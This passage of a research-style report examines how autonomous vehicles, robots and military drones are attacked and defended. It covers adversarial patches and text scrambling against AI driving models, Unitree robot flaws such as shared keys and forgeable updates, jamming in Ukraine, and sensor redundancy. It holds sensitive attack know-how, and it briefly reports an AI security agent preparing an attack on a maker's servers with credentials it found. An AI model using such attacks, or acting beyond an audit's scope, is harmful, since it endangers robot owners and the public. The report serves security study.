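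Commercial-grade software also contains many small precautions that research versions leave out. Baidu's open-source driving system, Apollo, smooths the paths of other vehicles before predicting where they will go, and may make no prediction for one that is barely moving. In one published attack, objects around a parked car made the targeted software predict that the car would pull out, but Apollo would probably not have predicted this. Apollo also limits its use of the neural network that researchers have shown how to fool, running it only when the other vehicle is close and the road lacks clear lane markings.

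Some errors are dangerous only in certain situations. Missing a stop sign is harmless if the car ahead has already stopped, and delayed detection is dangerous only at certain relative speeds. An attacker therefore has to find or create the right situation as well as fool the sensor. Weather, lighting and the attacker's ignorance of the vehicle's exact equipment make the result even less predictable.

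*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites an earlier study in which an attack made the detection software miss its target more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system. Testing only the detector would have made the attack look alarming.

### Precise deception and crude obstruction

The arithmetic that makes hiding a sign easier than faking one also applies to a whole vehicle. An attacker who wants a specific error to change how the vehicle drives needs that error to survive every stage of processing. If there are five stages after the sensor and the error has a 60% chance of passing each, it gets through 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the time. An attacker who only wants the vehicle to stop needs to cause serious uncertainty at just one stage. If the chance of that is 20% at each of the five stages,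 the vehicle stops 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of the time. The percentages are invented and the stages of a real vehicle are not independent, but the example illustrates why denial of service is so much easier than a hijack.

Interference usually has to last to stop a vehicle, because a false obstacle must persist for several frames before the planner responds to it. If the planner requires three frames in a row, a false obstacle that appears in 10% of frames has less than a 1% chance of triggering a response within ten frames. A fake sign that appears at the same rate but needs only one frame has a 65% chance. Crude electronic interference may therefore also fail on a commercial product if it is brief or affects only one sensor.

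Attacks that use real objects avoid this problem. The traffic cones that protesters used were present in every frame, and both a camera and a lidar would have detected them. Zhang and colleagues classify Ziwen Wan's use of ordinary objects against overcautious driving software as an attack on the planner. The sensor readings are correct, so fusion and tracking have no error to remove. These attacks still depend on the road layout and the planner's particular rules, but they affect the planner directly, whereas an error caused by a laser would have to get through fusion and tracking first.

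### Vehicles without separate stages

Zhang and colleagues left out both attacks on vehicles' networks and end-to-end models, the newer designs in which a single neural network does the whole job. The second omission matters for their argument because an end-to-end model may have no separate tracker or planner to filter out an error. Several research groups tested such models in 2026, mostly in simulation.

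Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked four driving models that score a fixed list of possible paths and take the highest-scoring one, with no safety check afterwards. An attacker who knew the network and could make unnoticeable changes to its front-camera images raised one model's collision rate from 1% to 38%. A simulated printed patch on another vehicle had a much smaller effect, raising the same model's rate from 1.3% to 13.6% and the least affected model's from 9.3% to 10.7%. The tests used recorded scenes, so they can't show whether a model would have corrected itself a moment later.

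In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tracked how camera interference affected driving by running two end-to-end models along a simulated route of 1,130 metres. The team did not interfere with the models' other sensors. The driving score was the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrank with each collision or traffic violation. When the team blurred every camera image, one model's score fell from 100 to 0.13 and the other's from 74 to 1.5. The first model still completed 65% of the route, so its low score was mainly due to violations.

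This is a worrying exception to the idea that crude interference only stops a robot. A cautious system should pull over when its camera is badly blurred, but this one kept driving. A different kind of interference, which put coloured strips across the images, produced something like denial of service. At its strongest, it left the same model stuck after about 3 metres, with no recorded collisions or violations.

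The second model has a safety controller that limits what the network can do, and Sahu and colleagues credit it with the model's generally smaller losses. The controller also made the model slow and prone to unnecessary stops, so it ran out of time and completed only 74% of the route even without interference. But the results vary a lot. In a few runs with interference, the second model scored 100, better than it did without any, so only the largest drops are meaningful.

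Models that also process language have other weaknesses. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) reports that patches in simulated scenes had success rates of 73.5% to 76% against three such models, measured largely by the actions the models recommended. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) changed the path of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models in up to 72% of cases by scrambling words and characters in their text instructions, which a person on the pavement normally cannot access.

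Physical tests of these systems have used very small vehicles. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an indoor attempt to steer a model car with patterns on a screen carried by another car. Nguyen and colleagues projected false lane lines in front of small research cars, which steered strongly off course. Each research car had a single camera, no sensor fusion and a network whose output went almost directly to the steering.

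In the test on four commercial cars, attacks had success rates nearly eight times lower than in the original papers. No comparable test of end-to-end driving products seems to have been published. The 2026 results might shrink as much on a finished product, but this would depend heavily on whether its makers had put independent checks between the neural network and the wheels.

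## Security audits of robots on sale

Someone who gets into a robot's software can command it directly without fooling its sensors, so sensor fusion and tracking don't help against this attack. Full access also makes stopping the robot about as easy as hijacking it.

Researchers audit robots that anyone can buy to find security weaknesses. They take a robot apart, copy the files from its storage and identify the programs, or services, it runs. They record what it sends over Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and the internet, check whether it would accept a forged software update, and search its files for passwords and keys (the secret numbers that encrypt and decrypt data). An audit shows what someone could do to that product, but not whether anyone has done it.

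### The Unitree G1

Researchers concentrate on the robot dogs and humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree, partly because they are affordable. The G1 humanoid costs about $20,000. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) gives the fullest account of the G1's security. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells security products for robots. A shorter paper, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), also describes a serious flaw that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre had found independently.

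That flaw was in the Bluetooth link that owners use to set up the robot's Wi-Fi. The link used the same keys on every unit of several models, including robot dogs, and the flaw gave anyone within range full control. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) calls it, to the magazine's knowledge, the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. The published demonstration only rebooted the robot, a brief denial of service, but Makris said an attacker could instead install hidden software and block later updates.

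The G1 also connected to outside servers within seconds of starting and sent them a report every 300 seconds on its battery, joints, motion sensors and running services. The two papers differ on whether it also sent sound and pictures. The full report describes the robot as a covert surveillance platform, while the shorter one says its limited inspection couldn't confirm this.

The full report records 187,378 bytes sent to the main server in ten minutes, or about 2,500 bits a second, which is far too little for live video. Yet both papers also give a rate of 1.03 million bits a second, roughly 400 times as much, and neither explains the difference. Unitree said it collects no private or sensitive data without the user's authorization, according to PC Gamer.

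The auditors also rate the G1's security B+ in the full report ("Grade B" in its conclusions), and in both papers they call its security design the most sophisticated they have seen in a commercial robot. The G1 encrypts its configuration files, creates new login credentials each time it starts, and blocked the auditors' attempts to watch its main program run. In both papers, the auditors also credit it with having no hardcoded secrets, which is hard to reconcile with the shared keys they describe. B+ seems generous for a robot that anyone nearby could take over, though it is a better fit for the file encryption alone.

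### Which secrets held

The encryption of the G1's configuration files is a good test of secrecy, but the papers label its layers differently. The full report describes three layers. The outermost only adds a header to the file. The middle layer is a standard cipher, and the innermost scrambles the data using a number computed from the robot's hardware identifiers. The shorter paper leaves out the header layer, so its "outer" layer is the full report's middle one.

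The standard cipher gave no protection because Unitree had stored the same 128-bit key in every G1's software, where the auditors' search found it in less than 0.02 seconds. Trying every possible key at a million guesses a second would take about 10²⁵ years.

More than 500 attempts to break the innermost layer failed, which the full report attributes to the layer's link to the hardware. The shorter paper describes the layer as "partially broken". The number that starts the scrambling has only 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possible values, so at a million guesses a second somebody could try them all in about 72 minutes. The team hadn't fully explored that search, and it might not have been enough, because they also didn't know how the robot computes the number or what one further scrambling step does.

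So the layer held at least partly because its formula was still unknown, which makes the 500 failures weak evidence for hardware binding. Serial numbers and network addresses aren't very secret either. A key stored in a security chip would have been a better test, but according to the full report, the G1 lacks such hardware.

Giving each robot its own key limits the damage when one leaks. If extracting a key takes a day, an attacker needs one day for a fleet of 1,000 robots that share a key, but 1,000 days if each robot has its own.

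Unitree's software updates had a similar weakness. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), published by AHA!, a group that discloses security flaws, reports that the updates' encryption depended on constants built into the robots' update program. Makris extracted these constants, which made it possible to forge an update that a robot couldn't distinguish from a real one. AHA! suggests using digital signatures instead. Unitree would sign each update with a private key that never leaves the company, and the robot would hold only a public key, which can check a signature but not create one. An attacker who extracted everything stored in the robot would then still be unable to forge an update.

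The official record, NVD (2026), states that the flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's current products that February, and that there was no publicly documented way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge.

Careless handling can also defeat a strong key. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes another audit of the G1, which took Olivier Laflamme, who has worked with Alias as an outside collaborator, about three months. The robot's Bluetooth key was encrypted, and only Unitree's cloud servers could decrypt it. But the servers would decrypt it for anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot.

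### How Unitree responded

In spring 2025, after researchers revealed a backdoor in an older robot dog, Unitree said its newer models were more secure and unaffected, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). In May, Makris and Finisterre contacted the company about the Bluetooth flaw, which did affect newer models. According to the timeline in AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), Unitree replied in July that a fix might take years, then stopped answering them, and they went public on 20 September.

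Nine days later Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! checked recent updates on 7 October and found that they did not repair the flaw. Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* reports that there was still no documented public patch a year later. That report is second-hand, so Unitree may have repaired the flaw without announcing it.

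Laflamme had a better experience in 2026. Unitree verified the findings quickly, corrected the ownership check on its servers about two months after the report and paid a $5,000 reward. But The Hacker News could not confirm any release that repaired the flaws inside the robot itself (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Those flaws are probably harder to fix, because a change to a server protects every robot at once, while new robot software has to be tested on a machine that walks and then installed on each unit.

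Unitree's earlier silence also affected how AHA! disclosed the update flaw in February 2026. AHA! published it without first notifying the company, citing past hostility to such reports.

### Audits of other robots

Similar problems turned up in very different machines:

- *Restaurant and delivery robots.* BobDaHacker (2025), in *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*, reported critical flaws across the range made by Pudu Robotics. This independent researcher got no answer from Pudu until they contacted its biggest customers.
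- *A robot vacuum.* Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer a DJI Romo with a game controller and accidentally gained access to thousands of them, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*. OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) puts the number at about 7,000, with live cameras and microphones.
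- *Yard robots.* Makris found that Yarbo's machines shared administrator passwords and had a remote connection that owners couldn't see. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* adds that an attacker could re-arm a mower after someone had pressed its emergency stop.
- *A mower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner.* Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found 38 flaws in these three with Alias's own AI agent. One set of credentials worked for the mower maker's entire fleet, and the team counted 267 connected robots that it could have sent commands to.

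The makers reacted very differently. Yarbo's co-founder accepted the core findings and admitted that the company's first response had been inadequate (Yarbo, 2026). Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, replied that it was not accepting vulnerability reports. DJI told a journalist that it had already fixed the vacuums, but about half an hour later Azdoufal showed thousands of them still reporting in, according to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*. DJI then released updates and reportedly paid Azdoufal $30,000, though some problems remained at the time, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*.

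Such flaws were already known in 2017, when the security firm IOActive demonstrated more than 50 of them in robots. Its researcher Lucas Apa told Fortune (2017) that there was little sign of repairs seven months after the firm had contacted the makers. One reason for the flaws may be that many robots started out as research tools. A robotics engineer said in Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* that Unitree's robot dogs often shipped with remote login and low-level control left on for developers, functions that carmakers usually turn off.

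Published audits are a biased sample, since a researcher who finds nothing has little to publish. South Korea's consumer watchdog helps correct for this because it chose six vacuum brands to compare and had no security product to sell. Malwarebytes reports that the watchdog found serious flaws in three Chinese models, while Samsung and LG did well. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) also found that security varied widely across six makes of four-legged robot. One make had no disclosed flaws, but no independent audit of it had been published.

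Alias's commercial interest is more reason to doubt its remedies than the vulnerabilities it reports. Unitree has acknowledged security vulnerabilities in its robots, and other researchers have broken into the G1 by different routes. The evidence that Alias's defence works is weaker. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded against an unprotected G1 and an unprotected robot mower, but failed when both ran Alias's own product. Someone without a stake in the product should repeat that test.

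The same paper describes the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which has required makers since September 2026 to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. From December 2027 they must also handle reported flaws and supply security updates for a declared support period. A maker in Hypershell's position would then find it hard to turn researchers away and keep selling in Europe.

Someone who wants to disable many robots would gain far more from a flaw in a company's servers than from one in a robot's Bluetooth. The Bluetooth attack on the G1 reaches perhaps 30 metres. But Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao described a cloud flaw that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet, according to the programme of a December 2025 congress held by the hackers' association CCC. Such a flaw could give an outsider the reach that Baidu's engineers may have had in Wuhan. None of these audits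 covered a robotaxi, however, so they can't show whether robotaxis have such a flaw.

### From specialist to hobbyist

Finding the G1's flaws required specialists and, in Laflamme's case, months of work. Using them can take much less skill and time, because researchers have published two programs that a hobbyist could use. Makris and Finisterre published working code for the Bluetooth flaw while robots were still vulnerable, and in February 2026 Makris released a tool for unpacking and rebuilding Unitree's updates.

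AI may also lower the skill needed to find flaws. Alias's agent took about 7 hours over its three robots, against an estimated 33 hours for human experts. The abstract refers to months of specialised research, which the paper's own estimate doesn't support. The times weren't controlled measurements, and an outside team working without the agent got similar results on the exoskeleton in about 5 hours. The agent probably does save time, but for specialists, since security professionals guided it.

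Azdoufal's case is better evidence that skill requirements are falling. He was not auditing DJI, and an AI coding assistant helped him work out how his vacuum communicated. But he was a software engineer, and his access depended on faulty authentication. A bystander with the same assistant would have had more trouble.

Real-world attacks are much harder to find than demonstrations. An alert about Laflamme's flaws from Rescana, a security vendor, describes only researchers' demonstrations and no known use by criminals or governments, although Rescana headlined it "active exploitation". In the GCVE database, the US cybersecurity agency likewise lists a proof of concept for the 2025 Bluetooth flaw and rates the attack as not automatable.

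That rating is somewhat at odds with the researchers' warning that one infected robot could infect others nearby. Laflamme tried this with his own method, but only on two robots in one room. Alias ran its AI agent on a G1 and had it prepare an attack on Unitree's servers, but chose not to log in with the credentials it had found. The full report calls this a successful counter-offensive, although Alias only prepared the attack.

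There seems to be no public record of an untrained person using either Unitree tool on a stranger's robot. The record may be incomplete, because an owner whose robot suddenly reboots could easily blame a glitch. Most of Unitree's robot dogs have also gone to laboratories, schools and hobbyists, so strangers have had less opportunity to interfere with them. That could change as the robots move into public places. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, for example, have tested a Go2, one of the models with the Bluetooth flaw. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that owners could protect themselves in the short term by turning off Bluetooth and using an isolated Wi-Fi network, but would have to hack their own robots to secure them properly.

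## Drones in war and the short life of a known weakness

Unitree seems to have left a known flaw in its robots unfixed for at least a year. Companies that supply drones for the war in Ukraine rarely have that long to fix one. Since 2022, the Russian and Ukrainian armies have each tried to cut the other's drones off from their pilots and from satellite positioning, and drone makers have kept changing their machines in response. The war is therefore the largest record so far of what happens when one side relies on a weakness in the other side's robots.

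Most of these drones are small multirotors called FPVs (for "first-person view"), which a pilot steers while watching video from the drone's camera through goggles. The pilot needs a link that carries commands to the drone and video back. Drones on longer flights tend to depend more on satellite positioning.

### Early losses to jamming

In May 2023 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Forces News' *Ukraine losing 10,000 UAV drones a month as it battles Russia* attributes the losses to other counter-drone weapons as well as jamming, so the figure is not a count of jammed drones alone. It is also rough, and according to UAS Vision, RUSI got it from three unnamed Ukrainian officers.

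The data is better for the Excalibur, a US artillery shell that steers by GPS. Like many drones, it depends on satellite positioning, though it isn't a robot. Kyiv Post reports that Ukrainian researchers studied nearly 3,000 of these shells and found that the share hitting their targets fell from 55% in January 2023 to 6% that August. Gunners therefore went from needing about two shells per hit to about 17. If the decline was steady, the hit rate halved roughly every two months.

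The researchers blamed Russian jamming. They also cautioned that Ukraine fired far fewer shells late in the period (Sun Journal), so the 6% is less certain than the 55%. But two artillery commanders said the problem led Ukraine to stop using the shells (The Japan Times, 2024), which suggests that the drop was real.

Drone makers could change their products faster, but their early designs didn't last either. The Estonian start-up KrattWorks sent its first drones to Ukraine in mid-2022 and expected them to need a redesign after about six months. They were obsolete within three, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*.

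### New frequencies

A simple response to a jammer is to use a frequency it doesn't cover. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* draws on interviews with 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers. It reports that first-person-view (FPV) drones mostly used two bands in 2023 but had spread over a much wider range by 2025. Jamming crews therefore needed far more equipment to protect the same stretch of front, and their coverage still has gaps.

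A drone that can change frequency is no longer limited to a few well-known channels, but it still needs a radio link, so defenders can adapt their jammers. How quickly they do so depends partly on whether they can get the parts. A Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret told The Kyiv Independent, in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, that his unit can lose overnight its ability to bring down a drone after Russian engineers change the drone's hardware or programming. He once waited ten or eleven months for 12 devices when he needed around 150.

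Russia has similar trouble. Its drones carry modules that protect satellite navigation from interference, and Ukrainian military intelligence identified 37 foreign-made components in those modules. The agency says sanctions have disrupted the supply, though it has an interest in saying so.

### Drones on a cable

A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries commands and video, so there is no radio link to jam. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on military radio, first documented Russian drones of this kind on 7 March 2024, and Ukraine copied them within a week, according to Molloy. Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* dates their first large-scale use to August 2024, when Russia used them against Ukrainian supply routes in Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine didn't have as many as Russia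 until about mid-2025.

One of Molloy's interviewees said that their company had already built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. This remedy for jamming therefore existed about two years before it spread, and price seems to explain much of the delay.

The cable limits the drone's range, which in January 2026 was typically 15 to 25 km, though there are reports of much longer flights. The spool is heavy, so the drone can carry less and turns less sharply, and the cable can snag. In the wooded parts of Kursk, Russian pilots had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers could spot the drones and shoot them down with shotguns.

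Cable is also expensive again. Its price has risen from about $4 to nearly $30 per kilometre, according to UA.NEWS's *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, which summarises a Financial Times report. The cable for one drone with a 30 km range can now cost nearly $1,000.

Fibre has therefore added to radio rather than replacing it. Ukraine's defence ministry took delivery of 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025, according to *Defense Ministry updates procurement mechanism for fiber-optic drones*. That is about 8% of the 4.5 million FPVs that Molloy reports Ukrainian companies making that year, although units may have got more fibre-optic drones from other sources. The share has probably grown, because by April 2026 the army had already received more than 92% as many as in all of 2025. Yaroslav Filimonov, who runs the Ukrainian jammer maker Kvertus, concluded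 in Novyny.LIVE's *Hunting drones* that fibre had not replaced radio. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the ministry's figures for 2025 support it.

Drones controlled through fiber-optic cable have no radio link to jam, so defenders have gone back to shooting them down. Forsal.pl's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym* describes a Ukrainian gun turret that tracks incoming drones by itself and fires once a person approves. More than ten military units had it by May 2026.

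### Software that finishes the flight

Another approach lets the drone carry on when the link fails. With a function called target lock, the pilot picks a target on the screen and the drone's software follows it for the last few seconds. According to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, former drone pilot Dmytro Zhluktenko calls this useful because pilots often lose the signal shortly before impact. Some drones can also navigate without satellites by comparing their camera images with stored images of the ground.

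Ukraine says some of its drones continued to their targets this way during the Operation Spiderweb raid in June 2025. A year later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* named greater autonomy as one of the innovations that had reversed recent Russian gains.

Such software usually replaces the link for only part of the flight. A person still chooses the target, and Filimonov saw no mass-produced drones in 2025 that could find and strike targets without an operator. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 km on its own might make an error and endanger civilians or its own side. A pilot needs the link that jammers attack to correct such an error.

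Fog can blind a drone's pilot, who relies on its camera, and a drone that also navigates by camera can lose its position. In November 2025, Russian vehicles broke through Ukrainian lines near Pokrovsk in fog that had blinded most Ukrainian drones. Ukraine then fitted many of its drones with thermal cameras, which can see through fog, according to Gândul's *Dronele termice de pe frontul ucrainean, semnal de alarmă pentru NATO*. Russia's gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to about 4 by the end of the year. The new cameras probably contributed to the slowdown, but the weather and heavy Russian casualties may have as well.

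### Satellite links that somebody else controls

Both armies have also put terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, on drones. The connection is relatively hard to jam and needs no cable. Russia never had official access, but its forces bought terminals on the grey market. In January 2026 they reportedly used drones with Starlink to hit supply vehicles up to 50 km from the front (Kitachayev, 2026, *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia’s War Effort?*).

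OSW (2026) reports that on 5 February SpaceX cut off Starlink terminals that were not registered in Ukraine. KAS, a German political foundation, estimated that this made Russian drone attacks near the front 20–40% less effective.

Estimates of how long Russia would need to recover varied widely. Within four days, Beskrestnov announced that substitute terminals were arriving at the front in large numbers. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Stupak guessed that Ukraine had about three months, possibly longer. KAS expected Russia to lack an adequate replacement for three to five years. In November, nine months after the cut-off, Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia was already using its own satellite network over Ukraine (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*). That makes the KAS forecast look doubtful, though the network may not be an adequate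 replacement.

Restrictions on SpaceX's Starlink satellites also disrupted Ukraine's drones in October. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) describes how the drones were by then using the satellites to hit moving vehicles dozens or even hundreds of kilometres behind the front. On 14 October they began losing their connections at speeds above 160 km/h. The limit dropped to 60–80 km/h the next day and then rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that SpaceX imposed the restrictions without warning, at the White House's request.

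This was a common-mode failure like the one in Wuhan, since one decision affected drones all along the front. Yet some Ukrainian makers are moving towards Starlink because a terminal costs about $300, much less than a long cable. Switching would make them more vulnerable to decisions made in Washington, though less affected by the price of glass fibre.

### How long each answer lasted

The last column here is a rough estimate from the dates above.

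| Answer to jamming | Dependence it removed | Dependence it brought | How long it kept its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frequencies | A few well-known channels | Newer radio parts | Weeks to a few months each time |
| Optical fibre | The radio link | Cable length, weight and price | More than two and a half years without an electronic answer, though soldiers can shoot the drones down |
| Onboard software | The link in the last seconds, and sometimes satellite positioning | A clear camera view and good stored images | At least 18 months so far, with a gap of one or two months in fog |
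| Satellite internet | A radio link to a pilot nearby | The provider's permission | For Russia, until SpaceX cut it off |

Most published estimates of how quickly drones and countermeasures change range from weeks to a few months. *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (The Strategist, 2025) reports that new technology lasted about seven months in 2022 and only four to six weeks by early 2025, but gives no source. A French parliamentary committee found that a countermeasure takes six weeks on average, according to *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (CityNews, 2026). A British air force officer told a conference that equipment needs an upgrade about every eight weeks (Breaking Defense), and the analyst Samuel Bendett put the cycle at two weeks to three months.

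These figures measure different things, although they look consistent. A maker may release a new version every eight weeks even if the old one still works. Some responses also take longer. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) reports that Ukraine was intercepting only 50–60% of Russia's new jet-powered drones at the beginning of summer 2026 and did not reach 77.4% until about December.

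There are also good reasons to distrust the numbers. Drone makers benefit when armies think last month's model is obsolete, and armies have reasons to exaggerate their successes and hide their losses. Failed countermeasures make poor news stories, so successes are probably over-represented. Even basic production figures differ. UA.NEWS reports that Russia plans to make 3.5 million FPVs in 2026, while Forsal.pl cites the Ukrainian commander-in-chief as putting the plan at more than 7.3 million. Molloy describes Ukraine's rise from 5,000 drones a year to 4.5 million as an increase of 900%, when it is 900-fold. Watling and Reynolds of RUSI are franker than most about the limits of such work, describing *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* as a series of field notes rather than an academic study.

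A single jamming method probably works for about "a few weeks to a few months", and a more precise estimate isn't justified. Jamming in general has lasted much longer. A Ukrainian captain who commands a jamming company said that front-line jammers were rapidly becoming less effective, according to Dragoman's *The “Waiters” Are Everywhere, Trench Electronic Warfare and Mortars Are Dying Out*. He is more credible than most because his judgement reflects badly on his own speciality. But in August 2026, pilots were still often losing their signal just before impact, and in October Secret's unit was still disrupting Russian drones on their way to Kyiv.

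### Whether delivery companies would move as fast

The useful life of a weakness is roughly

time to notice it + time to design a repair + time to get the repair into the machines.

War shortens all three. The Latvian drone maker DK Unity gets weekly reports from the front through a partner that works with more than 100 Ukrainian units. An army can also try an unfinished fix, because if it fails, the army usually loses just one more drone, while a robotaxi company shouldn't test unproven software among pedestrians.

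The third term may differ most. Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to Molloy, and an attack drone usually flies once. At that rate, a stock of, for example, 400,000 vulnerable drones would be gone in two months, and their replacements could be built with the fix. Delivery robots stay in service, so their operators have to refit them. A company refitting ten robots a day would need 200 days to finish a fleet of 2,000. It could send out a software fix much faster, but that wouldn't help if the robots lacked a necessary sensor.

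Armies also have more to gain. The cost of one successful flight is

price of the drone / chance that it gets through.

Suppose a $500 drone gets through jamming 10% of the time, so each success costs $5,000 on average. A $1,000 cable that raises the chance to 50% is worth buying even though it triples the drone's price, because the cost per success falls to $3,000. Suppose also that interference ruins 0.2% of a delivery robot's trips, and each ruined trip costs the company $20. Over 5,000 trips the company loses $200, so a $1,000 fix would be worth buying only if interference became more than five times as common.

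Civilian companies can still move quickly under pressure. Waymo faced an angry mayor and a public hearing, and it announced its repair about ten weeks after the San Francisco blackout, close to the wartime pace. Unitree was under less pressure and took much longer to deal with its Bluetooth flaw. The repairs weren't equally difficult, so pressure may explain only part of the difference.

US federal law bans private individuals and companies from using or selling jammers, and many other countries have similar rules. These bans protect delivery robots, but they also mean that the robots' makers rarely see jamming in service and can't freely test for it on public streets. A weakness that would last weeks in Ukraine might therefore remain in a delivery robot for years because hardly anyone has exploited it.

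The war is much weaker evidence of what untrained people can do. Secret's soldiers are specialists competing with other specialists. They have to identify unfamiliar signals, work out countermeasures and share them with other units, and even they often lack the right equipment. A bystander would have neither their training nor their equipment, but wouldn't need either to stop a delivery robot, since Carolyn Marvin stopped one by standing in its way.

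## How well technical defences work

Wartime drone makers find out within weeks whether a defence works, but makers of civilian robots see few attacks, so they have to rely much more on laboratory tests. Several of the most detailed recent tests cover lidar. There is less evidence on batteries, network links and the robot's body.

### Backups that fail together

The most common defence is redundancy, which means fitting two of something so that one can check the other or take over from it. Suppose each is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time (1% of 1%).

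Now suppose that a shared cause, such as thick fog, also disables both channels 0.5% of the time. If *n* channels each fail separately with probability *p*, and a shared cause disables all of them with probability *s*, the chance of losing everything is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*ⁿ.

With these illustrative figures, that is about 0.51%, or 51 times as high as before, and the shared cause accounts for 98% of it. A third channel of the same kind would hardly help, but halving the chance of the shared cause would nearly halve the total. Designers therefore gain more from making backups different from each other than from adding more of the same kind.

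Attackers make the problem worse. Two sensors rarely break by chance in the same second, but someone can deliberately interfere with both.

A car with several lidars may still have no backup lidar for any given part of its view. Lidars tend to interfere with one another when they scan the same area, so Sato and colleagues expect only one to cover each part. Cameras and radar are better backups because they work differently from lidar. Zhang and colleagues cite benchmark tests in which sensor fusion made systems more robust to attacks on a single sensor, but they also describe ways around it, such as false lidar data designed to outweigh the camera's.

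Using a variety of motion sensors is an inexpensive way to protect drones from acoustic interference. Sound at a sensor's natural frequency can disrupt its readings, so some flight controllers carry several sensors with different natural frequencies. A single tone is then unlikely to disrupt them all.

Different sensors can still disagree, and the software then has to choose which reading to use. Spencer Hallyburton, a doctoral candidate at Duke University, told Inside Autonomous Vehicles that nobody had sufficiently validated software for judging whether lidar and stereo cameras agree, or for deciding what to do if they don't. The article is undated, and robotaxi companies may have made progress since. A third sensor can break the tie, but only if it isn't affected by whatever made one of the others wrong.

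### Noticing a blocked sensor

A robot can monitor its sensors for dirt, glare or a cover over the lens. If a camera image loses most of its contrast, or a lidar records far fewer points than usual, the robot can clean the sensor, slow down, rely on other sensors or stop. Monitoring takes little or no extra hardware, but the software has to detect the problem in time.

Tesla's FSD, a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise, shows how hard it can be to detect impaired sensors. In mid-2021 Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and it added software to detect when the cameras couldn't see well enough. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, reviewed nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. It found that the software had either missed the problem or warned the driver only just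 before the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine.

NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026, and it now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In July the regulator was still asking Tesla which conditions the system could not recognise at all. In its letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it also requested material on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

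Nine crashes can't show how often the detection software fails, because nobody has published how often it worked. They do illustrate how glare degrades the cameras and presumably also the software that checks their view, since that software has no other sensor to compare them with. A radar would have kept measuring distances despite the glare.

A tarp should be easier to detect than glare, because it hides almost everything and stays in place. Detecting it can prevent a crash but doesn't restore the view, so a person who only wanted to stop the robot still succeeds.

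### The contest over lidar pulses

Pulse fingerprinting lets a lidar distinguish its own pulses from other light. The lidar sends pulses in pairs, varies the gap between them, and accepts echoes only if they have the expected gap. Manufacturers introduced this to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from interfering with one another, but it also protected well against early attempts to flood a lidar with false pulses.

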